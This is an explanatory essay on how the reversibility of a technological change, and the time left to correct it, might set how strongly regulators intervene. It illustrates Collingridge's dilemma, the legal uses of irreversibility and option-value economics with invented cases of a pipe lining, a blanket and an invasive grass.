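# Reversibility and correction windows as grounds for stepping up technology policy

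## Why would the chance to undo a change decide how strongly to intervene?

In technology policy, reversibility means how far, how fast and at what cost people can stop a change and undo its effects, and who can do so. A city can take down its traffic cameras in a month, but nobody can recall an introduced insect that has bred across a continent. Most technologies fall somewhere between the two, and many become harder to reverse as more people use them.

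Regulators usually decide how strongly to intervene based on how much damage a technology does, or on how likely damage is and how large it would be. Writers in environmental economics, law and the philosophy of technology have added another consideration, which is whether anyone could still correct a mistake once it was discovered. This suggests a policy in which authorities measure how reversible a change still is and how long it will stay so, and intervene more strongly as the chance to undo it shrinks. The idea is attractive and fairly old, but it requires measurements that are far from routine and a scale of responses that the best-known legal texts lack.

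### An invented case

Suppose a firm sells a polymer lining that water companies spray inside old iron pipes to stop leaks. Engineers run it on test rigs for two years and find no fault. This is lab learning, which means learning about harm through time and research, without wide use. Other effects may appear only once whole cities rely on lined pipes, and discovering those is learning by doing. Suppose also that the lining sheds traces of a compound that seeps into the groundwater and does not break down. Removing the lining solves the problem while concentrations are low, but above a certain concentration, no treatment makes the groundwater drinkable again.

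Whether a response can work in time depends on two durations. The correction window, T, is the time left before the bad outcome, here the loss of the groundwater, becomes unavoidable. The reaction time, τ, runs from a warning to the moment a response takes effect. If sampling teams need two years to confirm a first suspicious reading, the regulator needs one year to decide, and the companies need five to strip the pipes, then τ is eight years. If T is fifteen years, there are seven to spare. If T is six, the warning came two years too late, even though nobody is ill and the tap water passes every test.

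Meanwhile the companies adapt by letting their pipe-laying crews go, cutting their replacement budgets and ordering thinner pipes that hold only with a lining inside. This is lock-in, where switching away from a technology is very costly because people have built other things around it. Lock-in lengthens τ, while the build-up of the compound uses up T. Both reduce the companies' optionality, the range of worthwhile courses of action still open to them.

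### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but changing course is very hard.

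A technology becomes harder to change partly because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The other part is political. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a widely used technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless for a genuinely new technology, and worked instead on keeping the technology easy to change. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can fix it fast. He saw making corrigible decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, or to keeping future options open (flexibility). Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge looked for in nuclear power,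 system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such designs are slow and expensive to abandon, though they may be cheap to run at scale.

An inspector can observe all of these signs in the technology itself, without forecasting the harm it will do. Collingridge insisted on this, and it is why reversibility looks like a usable guide when people know very little.

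Croy directly challenges the case for corrigibility. Corrigibility costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution that nobody foresaw. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money was wasted. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible route may be reasonable. Genus and Stirling raise a related concern about climate change, where small, reversible steps are hard to reconcile with the need for fast, large-scale transformation.

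The objection defeats corrigibility as a complete rule, but it is weaker against corrigibility as one consideration among several. An engineer can rank a lining that peels off above one that bonds to the iron without knowing how either will affect anyone's health. Deciding how much extra to pay for the one that peels, however, requires some estimate of the possible harm. Croy reaches a similar position, arguing that prediction improves by degrees and that, while it is poor, developers should make sure at least some of the alternatives they pursue are corrigible.

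Experience since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than its starkest version implies. Parson observes that many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or energy flows, so regulators can recognise the danger even when the technology is new. They often act late and still catch up. Americans, for example, started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The difficult cases have mostly arisen when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use, as with the chlorofluorocarbons that destroy stratospheric ozone.

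Parson argues that late regulation can succeed only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Regulators can wait for proof when that condition holds, but when it doesn't, the chance to undo a change should be a separate factor in how strongly they intervene.

### Irreversibility in the law

Lawmakers have treated irreparable damage as a special case for more than fifty years. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* required federal agencies to write a detailed statement on any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must include "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Before Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, the requirement covered resources in general, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

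Congress now limits an ordinary impact statement to 150 pages and gives the agency two years to finish it. But the clause on irreversible commitments doesn't limit how much an agency may commit or prescribe a response when the amount is large. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that courts also require agencies to prepare the statement before they make any irretrievable commitment, while they can still weigh the effects.

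International law took up irreversibility through the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain. Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, whose government adopted a *Vorsorgeprinzip* calling for early detection of dangers and, where appropriate, action despite scientific doubt. By 1992 governments had written versions of it into several treaties and declarations. The most widely accepted version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change has nearly the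 same wording, and adds that climate policies should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) went much further in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency. It held that the prohibition on causing "massive and irreversible damage to the environment" is *jus cogens*, a norm so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), no international court had explicitly recognised such an obligation before.

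The word "irreversible" therefore has very different consequences in these texts. An American agency must report an irreversible commitment, a party to the climate convention should not use uncertainty as a reason to delay action against irreversible damage, and under the Inter-American Court's opinion a state must not cause such damage at all. The texts contain no scale for degrees of reversibility, so an official who finds that a project is half reversible, or reversible for only another ten years, has no guidance on which response fits. Sunstein calls the underlying idea "poorly defined", and scholars dispute what the word covers, since in one sense every loss is permanent.

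Courts have mostly used irreversibility as a yes-or-no test. In a 2006 Australian case summarised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2006), a council had refused a mobile phone mast because residents feared its radiation. The judge found that emissions met the safety standard and that the precautionary principle did not apply without a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The mast went ahead. A few American statutes come closer to using irreversibility as a trigger, because finding it changes what officials may do next. Sunstein cites rules on federal spending and on the clean-up of toxic sites that waive a planning requirement when officials must act to avoid an irreversible loss of natural resources. However, these rules involve no measurement and only one step.

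Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, concedes that Principle 15 leaves "serious" and "irreversible" undefined, but replies that no general legal principle works as a decision rule by itself. "Proportionality" is just as vague until someone supplies a method for applying it. Stirling also argues that precaution need not mean prohibition, and often means gathering better information and comparing more alternatives. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it does not provide a method for applying it. The philosopher Per Sandin, whose scheme appears in *A Precautionary Tale*, divides any version of the principle into a threat, a degree of uncertainty, an action and a command. Principle 15 has all four, but it does not call for stronger action when a threat is harder to reverse.

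### From a principle to a procedure

The proposal is an attempt at the missing method. It has three parts:

1. Authorities measure how reversible the change still is and how much time is left, which means estimating T and comparing it with τ.
2. They fix triggers in advance. A trigger is a value of a monitored indicator at which a stated response must begin.
3. They attach a stronger response to each successive trigger, which produces an escalation ladder running from monitoring to prohibition.

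A regulator might base its response to the pipe lining on the spare time, T minus τ. If the spare time is above ten years, the companies sample the groundwater. Below ten, they may line only a limited number of new pipes. Below five, all new lining stops, and below two, they start stripping out the old lining. These thresholds are invented, as is the lining. With T at fifteen years and τ at eight, the spare time is seven years, so the limit on new pipes would already apply.

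Fixing the values beforehand saves time, since a regulator who has already settled the response can remove the year for deciding from τ. It also helps officials resist political pressure. Parson describes work on fisheries and similar resources by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that whenever the safe catch is uncertain, political forces push for the optimistic reading and the fleet takes too much. A threshold is harder to change under such pressure if officials set it before anyone has much to lose.

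The most familiar alternative is to wait for proven harm. Suppose epidemiologists would need seven years of health records to show that the compound makes people ill. The decision would take another year and stripping the pipes another five, so the response would take effect in year thirteen. That is soon enough if the window is fifteen years, but a year too late if it is twelve. A regulator who acted on the confirmed groundwater reading would have finished in year eight. Sunstein describes the two attitudes as "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". Waiting is often sensible, but it fails if less than the necessary reaction time is left once harm is proven.

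Multiplying the probability of damage by its size avoids the need for proof, but it can miss whether a change can be undone. Suppose two linings each have a 5 per cent chance of causing 2 billion dollars of damage if left in place, so the product for each is 100 million dollars. The companies can peel one out within a year, but the other leaves a compound in the ground permanently. A single multiplication leaves out the companies' later decisions. An analyst who included them would give the removable lining a lower figure, because the companies would pull it at the first sign of trouble. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of not committing now when better information will arrive before a later decision.

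The size of the harm still matters. A lining that permanently stained the pipes blue would be irreversible but would justify no intervention. Principle 15 refers to "serious *or* irreversible" damage, which on a literal reading would cover the blue stain. The Inter-American Court's wording, "massive *and* irreversible", excludes it. A workable ladder needs a minimum level of possible harm before T and τ count.

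The proposal also needs defensible estimates. In arguing for precaution, Stirling objects to conventional risk assessment because experts compress deep uncertainty into a single probability and then treat it as settled science. A single figure for T could be misused in the same way. An authority's estimate would be easier to defend if it published a range and said which assumptions drove it, but it would then have to decide which end of the range to use for the trigger.

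That choice determines which mistakes it makes. After a false alarm, the companies strip out a harmless lining and the leaks return, whereas a missed alarm loses the city its groundwater. The usual argument for acting early is that the companies can spray the pipes again but cannot clean the ground. This argument holds only while the intervention is also easy to undo, and a ban may not be, because the firm that makes the lining may not survive it. Parson accepts that regulators facing deep uncertainty will sometimes have to control more than proves necessary, and concludes that they must be able to loosen such controls as well as tighten them. On the ladder for the pipes, that means stating beforehand which reading would allow the spraying to resume.

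## What makes a technological change irreversible?

Taken literally, the word "irreversible" covers every event, because time runs one way. Sunstein points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the use of that oil during those years is lost too. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends largely on how narrowly people describe it. A state that builds a highway can tear it up later, but it can never go back and use the land differently during the month of construction.

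At the opposite extreme, a change counts as reversible if people could in principle undo its effects with enough time, energy and money, and then nothing is irreversible. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) rejects both extremes because a word that applies to everything or to nothing cannot inform policy.

Sunstein identifies two kinds of loss that people fear when they call a harm irreversible: the loss of flexibility and the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. Economists call the value of flexibility quasi-option value, and on this reading it makes sense to pay something extra to keep a choice open. The extinction of a tiger species is a loss of the second kind, because people who grieve over it do not think of the tigers as a sum of money that they could recover elsewhere. Sunstein adds that distinctive things are not infinitely valuable, since people will pay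 only a limited amount to protect an endangered species.

Either loss can occur without the other. Suppose a water company demolishes a medieval water tower and installs an electric pump. The company can still supply water in all the ways it could before, but the town has lost something no pump can replace. If the company instead signs a thirty-year contract for an unremarkable filter, it destroys nothing anyone cherishes but gives up the chance to switch. Sunstein thinks flexibility best fits climate change and distinctive loss best fits extinction. Only flexibility leads fairly directly to a policy, spending more on precaution. Sunstein admits that distinctive loss is hard to put into practice.

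### How long is too long

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for natural-science articles on environmental changes caused by people, and screened the full text of 996. Irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part in the argument or results of 91 articles. More than half of these used the idea as a key criterion of analysis, but 74.7 per cent of the 91 gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38.1 per cent of those contained a warning.

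Buhr and colleagues accept that specialists who study the same glaciers may understand each other without a definition, but point out that readers from other fields need one. They also left out research that treats societies and ecosystems as a single system, so their figures describe ecologists and climate scientists better than they describe engineers or regulators.

The review distinguishes two senses of "irreversible". A change is categorically irreversible if it can never be undone, as with extinction. It is relatively irreversible if it cannot be undone on the scale of time or space that concerns people, as with the loss of land ice that would take geological time to grow back. The boundary between the two can move. Buhr and colleagues mention proposed "de-extinction" technologies, whose promoters hope to reverse even extinction.

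Anyone who uses the relative sense has to state a period, and the choice can change the answer. The review reproduces two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the glossary of the IPCC's fifth assessment, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change took. In the glossary of the sixth, natural recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose an ice sheet takes 3,000 years to melt and would take 3,000 to regrow. The loss is reversible under the older definition, because recovery is no slower than the melting was, but irreversible under the newer one for anyone planning a century or two ahead.

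The newer definition suits policy better, since the time that matters to a coastal town has little to do with how fast the ice melted. But someone has to choose the time scale. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The choice between them depends on what people owe to later generations, and Buhr and colleagues, who discuss both studies, think it should be open to democratic debate.

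Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. This makes sense for describing the climate, but technology policy is usually concerned with what people could repair. A harbour full of silt might take five centuries to clear on its own but one summer with dredgers. If deliberate repair counts, whether a change is reversible depends partly on the price of repairing it. Buhr and colleagues observe that calling a change irreversible can amount to a decision that its effects are "too costly to reverse". An official who hears that a river is beyond saving should therefore ask whether its chemistry makes restoration impossible or whether restoration is too expensive.

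### Stopping and undoing

A technology differs from a melting ice sheet in that people keep making and using it. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of technology, therefore sets two conditions for a reversible technology:

1. People are able to stop its further development and deployment.
2. People are able to undo the undesirable outcomes it has already had.

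A technology is fully reversible if people can both stop using it and undo its effects. A government that closed every nuclear reactor tomorrow would stop the technology but still have the radioactive waste.

Whether people can stop a technology depends heavily on their institutions, so the same equipment can be more reversible in one country than in another. Bergen compares the history of nuclear power in several countries. India's programme continued because a central department and the prime minister controlled it, secrecy deprived opponents of information, and the government linked reactors to national independence. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of a technology that its supporters had promised would be cheap, and new environmental laws let opponents go to court. Private investors lost interest, and the expansion had stopped by the end of the 1970s.

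Psychology can also make a change harder to reverse. Sunstein discusses a case about environmental impact statements in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, suggested that decision-makers have a deep-rooted instinct against tearing down what they have built. Officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, even if the law lets them abandon either.

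Undoing the outcomes can mean several things, which Bergen ranks from most to least reversible:

- Remediation: people remove the source of the problem and let the affected system recover largely through its own processes.
- Reconstruction: people remove the source and actively rebuild the earlier state.
- Containment: people leave the source in place and shield potential victims from it.
- Compensation: people pay the victims because even containment is impossible.

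With the invented pipe lining, the companies could strip the pipes and leave the groundwater to dilute the compound, or strip them and pump the water through a treatment plant. They could also contain the harm by closing the contaminated wells, or pay households for the loss. Bergen notes that containment might in principle be as safe as reconstruction, but it would be less reversible because the source remains. Compensation barely counts as undoing anything. In an example Pols and Romijn borrow, a loaf of bread may compensate someone for a lost glass of water, but it is no substitute for the water.

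*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". Verbruggen judges it by how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how far a substitute can replace what people lost. The degrees run from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Whether something counts as a substitute depends on what people valued about the original, and so on how much weight they give to its identity and how much to its function. Once they have settled that, the cost of revoking the action at a given time measures how revocable it is.

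This is attractive for a regulator because officials already know how to estimate costs and dates. Pols and Romijn object that a definition based on function can miss whatever people value for its own sake. If a new Eiffel Tower did everything the old one did, many people would still consider the original gone. The objection is fair against Verbruggen's one-line definition but weaker against the full scheme, which allows people to put all the weight on identity. In that case, though, cost can no longer measure the reversibility of losing the tower, because no amount of money would bring the original back. Sunstein's distinctive losses pose the same problem, and an assessment needs to list them separately.

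### Irreversible for whom

Pols and Romijn define a change as irreversible *for a particular party* if it meets three conditions. The party expects the effects to last for its lifetime or longer, it cannot acquire the means to undo them, and the effects include either the loss of something it has reason to consider irreplaceable or the creation of something it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. Because parties differ in their means of undoing a change, a new law can be irreversible for an individual citizen but easily reversible for the government that passed it.

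Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible if some group cannot reverse it but humanity as a whole could, and universally irreversible if even a worldwide effort would fail. Large-scale deforestation may be locally irreversible, while the death of a language's last speaker is universally irreversible. Pols and Romijn's main case is Tanzania, where the government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will still exist when such a lease ends, but the smallholders who farmed the land will have died.

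This definition reveals an injustice that a national average would hide, since the people who start a change are often not the ones who have to live with it. Under the lifetime test, however, pollution that lasts thirty years could be irreversible for a woman of seventy and reversible for her grandson, even though he will live with it for longer. Pols and Romijn keep their related definition of irreversible *harm* broad to identify changes that need closer ethical attention. It works well for that, but less well for ranking changes by degree.

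People who can stop a technology may also have good reason not to. Hofbauer's *Putting Cats Back Into Bags. On the Reversibility of Solar Geoengineering* examines a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Hofbauer distinguishes *socio-political* reversibility, which concerns the institutional and political means of ending the research or spraying, from *environmental* reversibility, which concerns physical and chemical effects such as altered rainfall. Some critics fear that a research programme alone would create interests strong enough to override later objections. If countries began spraying, they would have to continue until carbon dioxide fell to a safer level, because stopping sooner would cause very rapid warming, known as termination shock.

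Solar geoengineering could meet Bergen's condition about stopping in a purely legal sense, because a treaty body might have full authority to ground the aircraft. That authority would be of little use if exercising it caused a disaster. Regulators who ask whether they can stop a technology also need to ask what would happen to the people who had come to depend on it.

### Why full reversibility is out of reach

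Bergen identifies three dilemmas that make it hard for engineers to maximize reversibility, even if reversibility is good.

Making the effects of a technology easier to undo can make the technology itself harder to stop. Bergen calls this the internal dilemma, or the reversibility paradox. For example, a country could separate the long-lived elements from its nuclear waste and transmute them into others, which would come closer to removing the hazard than burial does. But the plants would require such large investments and such complex infrastructure that the country might find them at least as hard to abandon as a burial programme.

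A technology needs some stability to work at all. Water companies can line pipes only if they have suppliers, trained crews and settled safety rules. The more established these become, the better the lining works and the harder it is to give up. A regulator could keep the companies free to switch by approving the lining for only a month at a time, but no supplier would build a factory on those terms.

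The ethical dilemma comes from Bergen's reading of the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. People need technology to help others, so refusing to develop it would be a failure of responsibility. Yet every technology treats some people as objects and falls short of what they are owed, so it should remain open to their objections and to change. Bergen finds no formula for trading off help against openness.

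The thesis concludes that some reversibility is desirable and feasible, but full reversibility is neither. It leaves open how much weight reversibility should carry against safety, benefits and other values. A regulator can use Bergen's conditions to assess how reversible a technology is, but needs other grounds for deciding how reversible it should be.

### A blanket and a grass

Two hypothetical technologies illustrate these distinctions. The first is an electric blanket. A firm sells 200,000 of them before discovering that some overheat. It halts sales within a week, contacts its customers and offers a refund of 40 dollars for each blanket returned. Six months later it has recovered 170,000 blankets, or 85 per cent, and paid 6.8 million dollars in refunds.

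This is about as reversible as a technology gets, but only some of the harm can be undone. Builders can reconstruct a burned bedroom, but the firm can only compensate someone with scars, and a death is irreversible. The recall also depends on a solvent firm with a list of its customers. If the firm had gone bankrupt or kept no records, the blanket would have been much less reversible, even with the same wiring.

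The second technology is a grass that a seed company has engineered to tolerate salt, so that farmers can graze cattle near the sea. The grass breeds with wild grasses and invades salt marshes. The company can halt sales within a week, as the blanket firm did, but the grass keeps spreading. Stopping it requires removing the plants, which gets harder every season. In the first summer the grass covers forty hectares, and a crew could dig it out for 2 million dollars. Ten years later it grows along the coasts of three countries.

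Bergen assigns the task of stopping nuclear waste disposal to an "authorised body", but doubts that the same approach works for technologies without central control, such as genetically modified seeds. The grass poses a similar problem, because no single government could clear all three coasts, and farmers who now graze cattle on it might oppose any attempt. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the invasion could be locally irreversible for a village of reed cutters as soon as the grass reached their marsh, long before it was irreversible for everyone.

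People could also disagree about what had been lost. A coastal engineer might find that the new grass holds the mud as well as the old grass did and conclude that the marsh still functions. A botanist who valued the original plants would call the same marsh destroyed.

### A working definition

To apply the definition of reversibility given at the outset, an assessment has to cover four things:

- Cost is everything that people would have to spend or give up to stop the change and undo its effects, including any harm that stopping would itself cause.
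- Time runs from the decision to act until the effects are gone, and assessors compare it with a horizon that they have stated and defended.
- Completeness is how much of a specified earlier condition would return, and whether by remediation, reconstruction or something weaker. Assessors list irreplaceable losses separately.
- Who can act covers the parties with both the power and the means to reverse the change, as well as the affected parties who have neither.

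An assessment also needs a date, because the answers change. For the two invented technologies they might look like this:

| | Blanket, at the recall | Grass, first summer | Grass, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.8 million dollars in refunds | 2 million dollars | Unknown, and rising every season |
| Time | Six months | One summer | Decades, if ever |
| Completeness | 85 per cent of blankets recovered; injuries and deaths remain | Nearly full, if the crew finds every plant | Partial at best; the original marsh may be gone |
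| Who can act | The firm | The company or one government | Three governments acting together |

For the grass, the correction window closes somewhere between the last two columns. On this definition, a change is irreversible without qualification only when no party could restore the specified condition within the stated horizon at any cost. In every other case, "irreversible" is shorthand, and anyone who uses it should be able to say what reversal would cost, how long it would take and who would have to do it.

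Combining the four answers into a single score requires a judgement about how much each one matters. A recall recovers 85 per cent of the blankets in six months, whereas a slow clean-up might make an aquifer fully drinkable after thirty years. The recall is faster but less complete, so neither change is simply more reversible. To rank them, an official must first decide how many more years it is worth waiting to recover the last 15 per cent.

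## What is it worth to keep options open?

Keeping a technology reversible usually means giving something up. A regulator who holds back a useful product, for example, gives up its benefits in the meantime. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much is worth giving up to keep options open. Their answer depends mainly on what people expect to learn and when.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) founded this line of work with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In an example Sunstein takes from them, the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, before they can assess the costs and benefits. They can still log the forest later if they preserve it now, but they cannot undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the ...". This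 adjustment is called the quasi-option value, and it applies even to people who are not averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

### A decision with two dates

The invented pipe lining can serve as an example if the city has only one decision to make. Amounts are in millions of dollars and ignore interest. Lining the pipes now saves the city 10 this period in water that would have leaked. Next period, researchers find out whether the lining is safe. If it is, having it in place is worth another 20. If it contaminates the groundwater, having it in place costs 30. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the research findings don't depend on whether the city has lined any pipes.

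A city that ignored the research would line its pipes now, because lining is worth 10 plus the average of +20 and −30, or 5, and never lining is worth 0.

A city that waits gives up the first 10 but installs the lining only if the news is good. It gains 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. If nobody can remove the lining, installing it now gains an average of only 5, so waiting is better.

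The comparison changes if the companies can remove the lining at a cost *c* as soon as the bad news arrives, before any damage occurs. The city then saves the first 10 whether the news is good or bad, and later gains 20 if it is good or pays *c* if it is bad.

| Choice | If the news is good | If the news is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line now, with no way to remove it | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 5 |
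| Wait, then decide | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Line now, and remove it if necessary | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − *c* | 20 − *c*/2 |

Waiting is better only if 20 − *c*/2 is less than 10, which means that *c* must exceed 20. The regulator can therefore use a reversal cost of 20 million dollars as a trigger. The city may line its pipes if stripping them would cost less than that, and should wait if it would cost more. Once the cost reaches 30 million, removing the lining saves nothing compared with suffering the damage, and lining now is again worth only 5 million.

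The threshold of 20 comes from comparing the immediate benefit of lining now with the expected cost of removal. If the news is good, the city collects the later gain whether it lines now or waits, so that gain doesn't affect the comparison. Lining now earns an immediate benefit *b* but carries a probability *q* of having to pay the removal cost *c*. Waiting is better when *q* × *c* is greater than *b*, which means *c* must be greater than *b*/*q*. Here *b* is 10 and *q* is one half, so *c* must be greater than 20. If removal would cost more than the damage, the damage replaces *c*.

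In this calculation, a technology's eventual value, which its promoters tend to stress, affects whether to wait only if delay would reduce it, for example because the supplier would go out of business in the meantime. The regulator would then add the expected reduction to *b*.

The odds matter a great deal. If the chance of bad news were one in four, the threshold would rise to 40, more than the 30 at stake. Lining now would be worth 17.5 and waiting 15, so the city should go ahead even if nobody could remove the lining later. Irreversibility alone is not enough to justify waiting. This supports Croy's point that the right amount to spend on corrigibility depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be.

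A regulator who uses this trigger also has to forecast what stripping will cost when the research is finished, because lock-in may have raised the cost by then. If stripping costs 12 today, the cost rises by 3 a year as the companies lay thinner pipes, and the research takes four years, stripping will cost 24 by the end. So the city should wait, even though today's cost is safely below the threshold.

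### The general argument

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the general case using a tract of wild land that an authority can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, and B₂ depends on an unknown, θ. E is the average over the possible values of θ.

If the authority preserves the land in the first period and learns nothing afterwards, it has to choose the second-period action that is better on average. The value of preserving now is then

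V* = B₁(preserve) + max{E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)]}.

If the authority learns θ before the second period, it can choose the better action in each case, and preserving now is worth

V̂ = B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ)}].

The quasi-option value is V̂ − V*. It cannot be negative, because a choice fitted to each outcome does at least as well on average as a single choice for all outcomes. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Developing now has the same value with or without the information, because an authority that has already developed the land cannot act on what it learns. The prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for preservation but cannot weaken it.

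For the pipes, V̂ is 10. V* is zero, because a city that had to plan without the research would choose never to line. The quasi-option value is therefore 10, and the prospect of research raises the threshold for lining now by that amount, from an immediate saving of 5 to one of 15.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is partly real. Botanists searching a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco had found a wild relative of maize that grows back every year, and breeders hoped to use it to produce a perennial crop. Developing the land before the discovery would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the area would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits of development were $3.111 billion, about four times the $763 million expected from preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million,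 so development should have gone ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed the land for any immediate advantage.

These figures depend on invented probabilities, and Fisher and Hanemann say that a real application would need a survey of the area and its species. Still, the figures show that a fairly unlikely discovery can justify a substantial delay.

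Quasi-option value is the gain from making a decision in a better way. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, some writers mistakenly treat it as another benefit of a forest, to be added to benefits such as timber and recreation. The 10 that the city expects from waiting already includes it, so adding another 10 would count it twice. An analyst who compares lining now with waiting for the research, as in the table, doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value.

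### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment use a related but different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). It compares a firm that can postpone building a factory with one that must build now or never. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the difference between the two firms' prospects.

In the pipe example, a city that can wait expects 10 and one that must decide now or never expects 5, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, 5. The quasi-option value is 10 because it measures only what the research adds once the city has decided to wait, and ignores what the city loses by waiting. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) similarly describes the quasi-option value as the value of learning if one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net value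 of preserving when one will learn.

Both measures lead to the right decision when used correctly, but their rules differ. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value means that the city should wait, whereas a positive quasi-option value means only that the benefit of lining now must exceed a threshold. If the immediate saving were 18 instead of 10, lining now would be worth 13 and waiting still 10. The Dixit–Pindyck value would fall to zero, but the quasi-option value would remain 10. An official who took that 10 as a reason to wait would cost the city 3 million dollars.

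The two measures coincide only in special cases. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that they were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow the large body of results on financial options. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts that Mensink and Requate found a faulty inequality in the argument, and that Fisher conceded in 2005 that the equivalence was not general.

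The same paper calculates both values for Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example. A factory costs 1,600 dollars and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 dollars this year and, from next year, for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 600 dollars. Waiting to see the price is worth 773, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173. A firm that had to commit now to building next year, without seeing the price, could expect 545. The quasi-option value is the difference between that and 773, about 227.

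These terms are not used consistently, however. The OECD's formula for "quasi-option value" subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, which gives 5 instead of 10 for the pipes. Environmental economists also use "option value" for a third quantity, which comes from people's aversion to risk and can be negative. A regulator who receives an estimate of option value should therefore ask for the formula before comparing the estimate with other figures.

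### Sunstein's principle

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an option to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes what people pay for the option as a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

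The comparison with finance is fairly close. In one of Sunstein's examples, an investor buys land with gold deposits that are too expensive to mine. The purchase makes sense if the cost of extraction might fall, since the owner could then mine the gold but would not have to. Similarly, a city that waits gives up 10 million dollars of saved water in return for the right, but not the obligation, to line its pipes next period.

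Sunstein adopts from Fisher three conditions for giving extra value to a reversible choice. Future costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to uncertainty and irreversible damage but does not mention learning. This omission matters because keeping options open has no value if nobody will ever know more than they do today, and regulators then have to decide on the evidence they already have.

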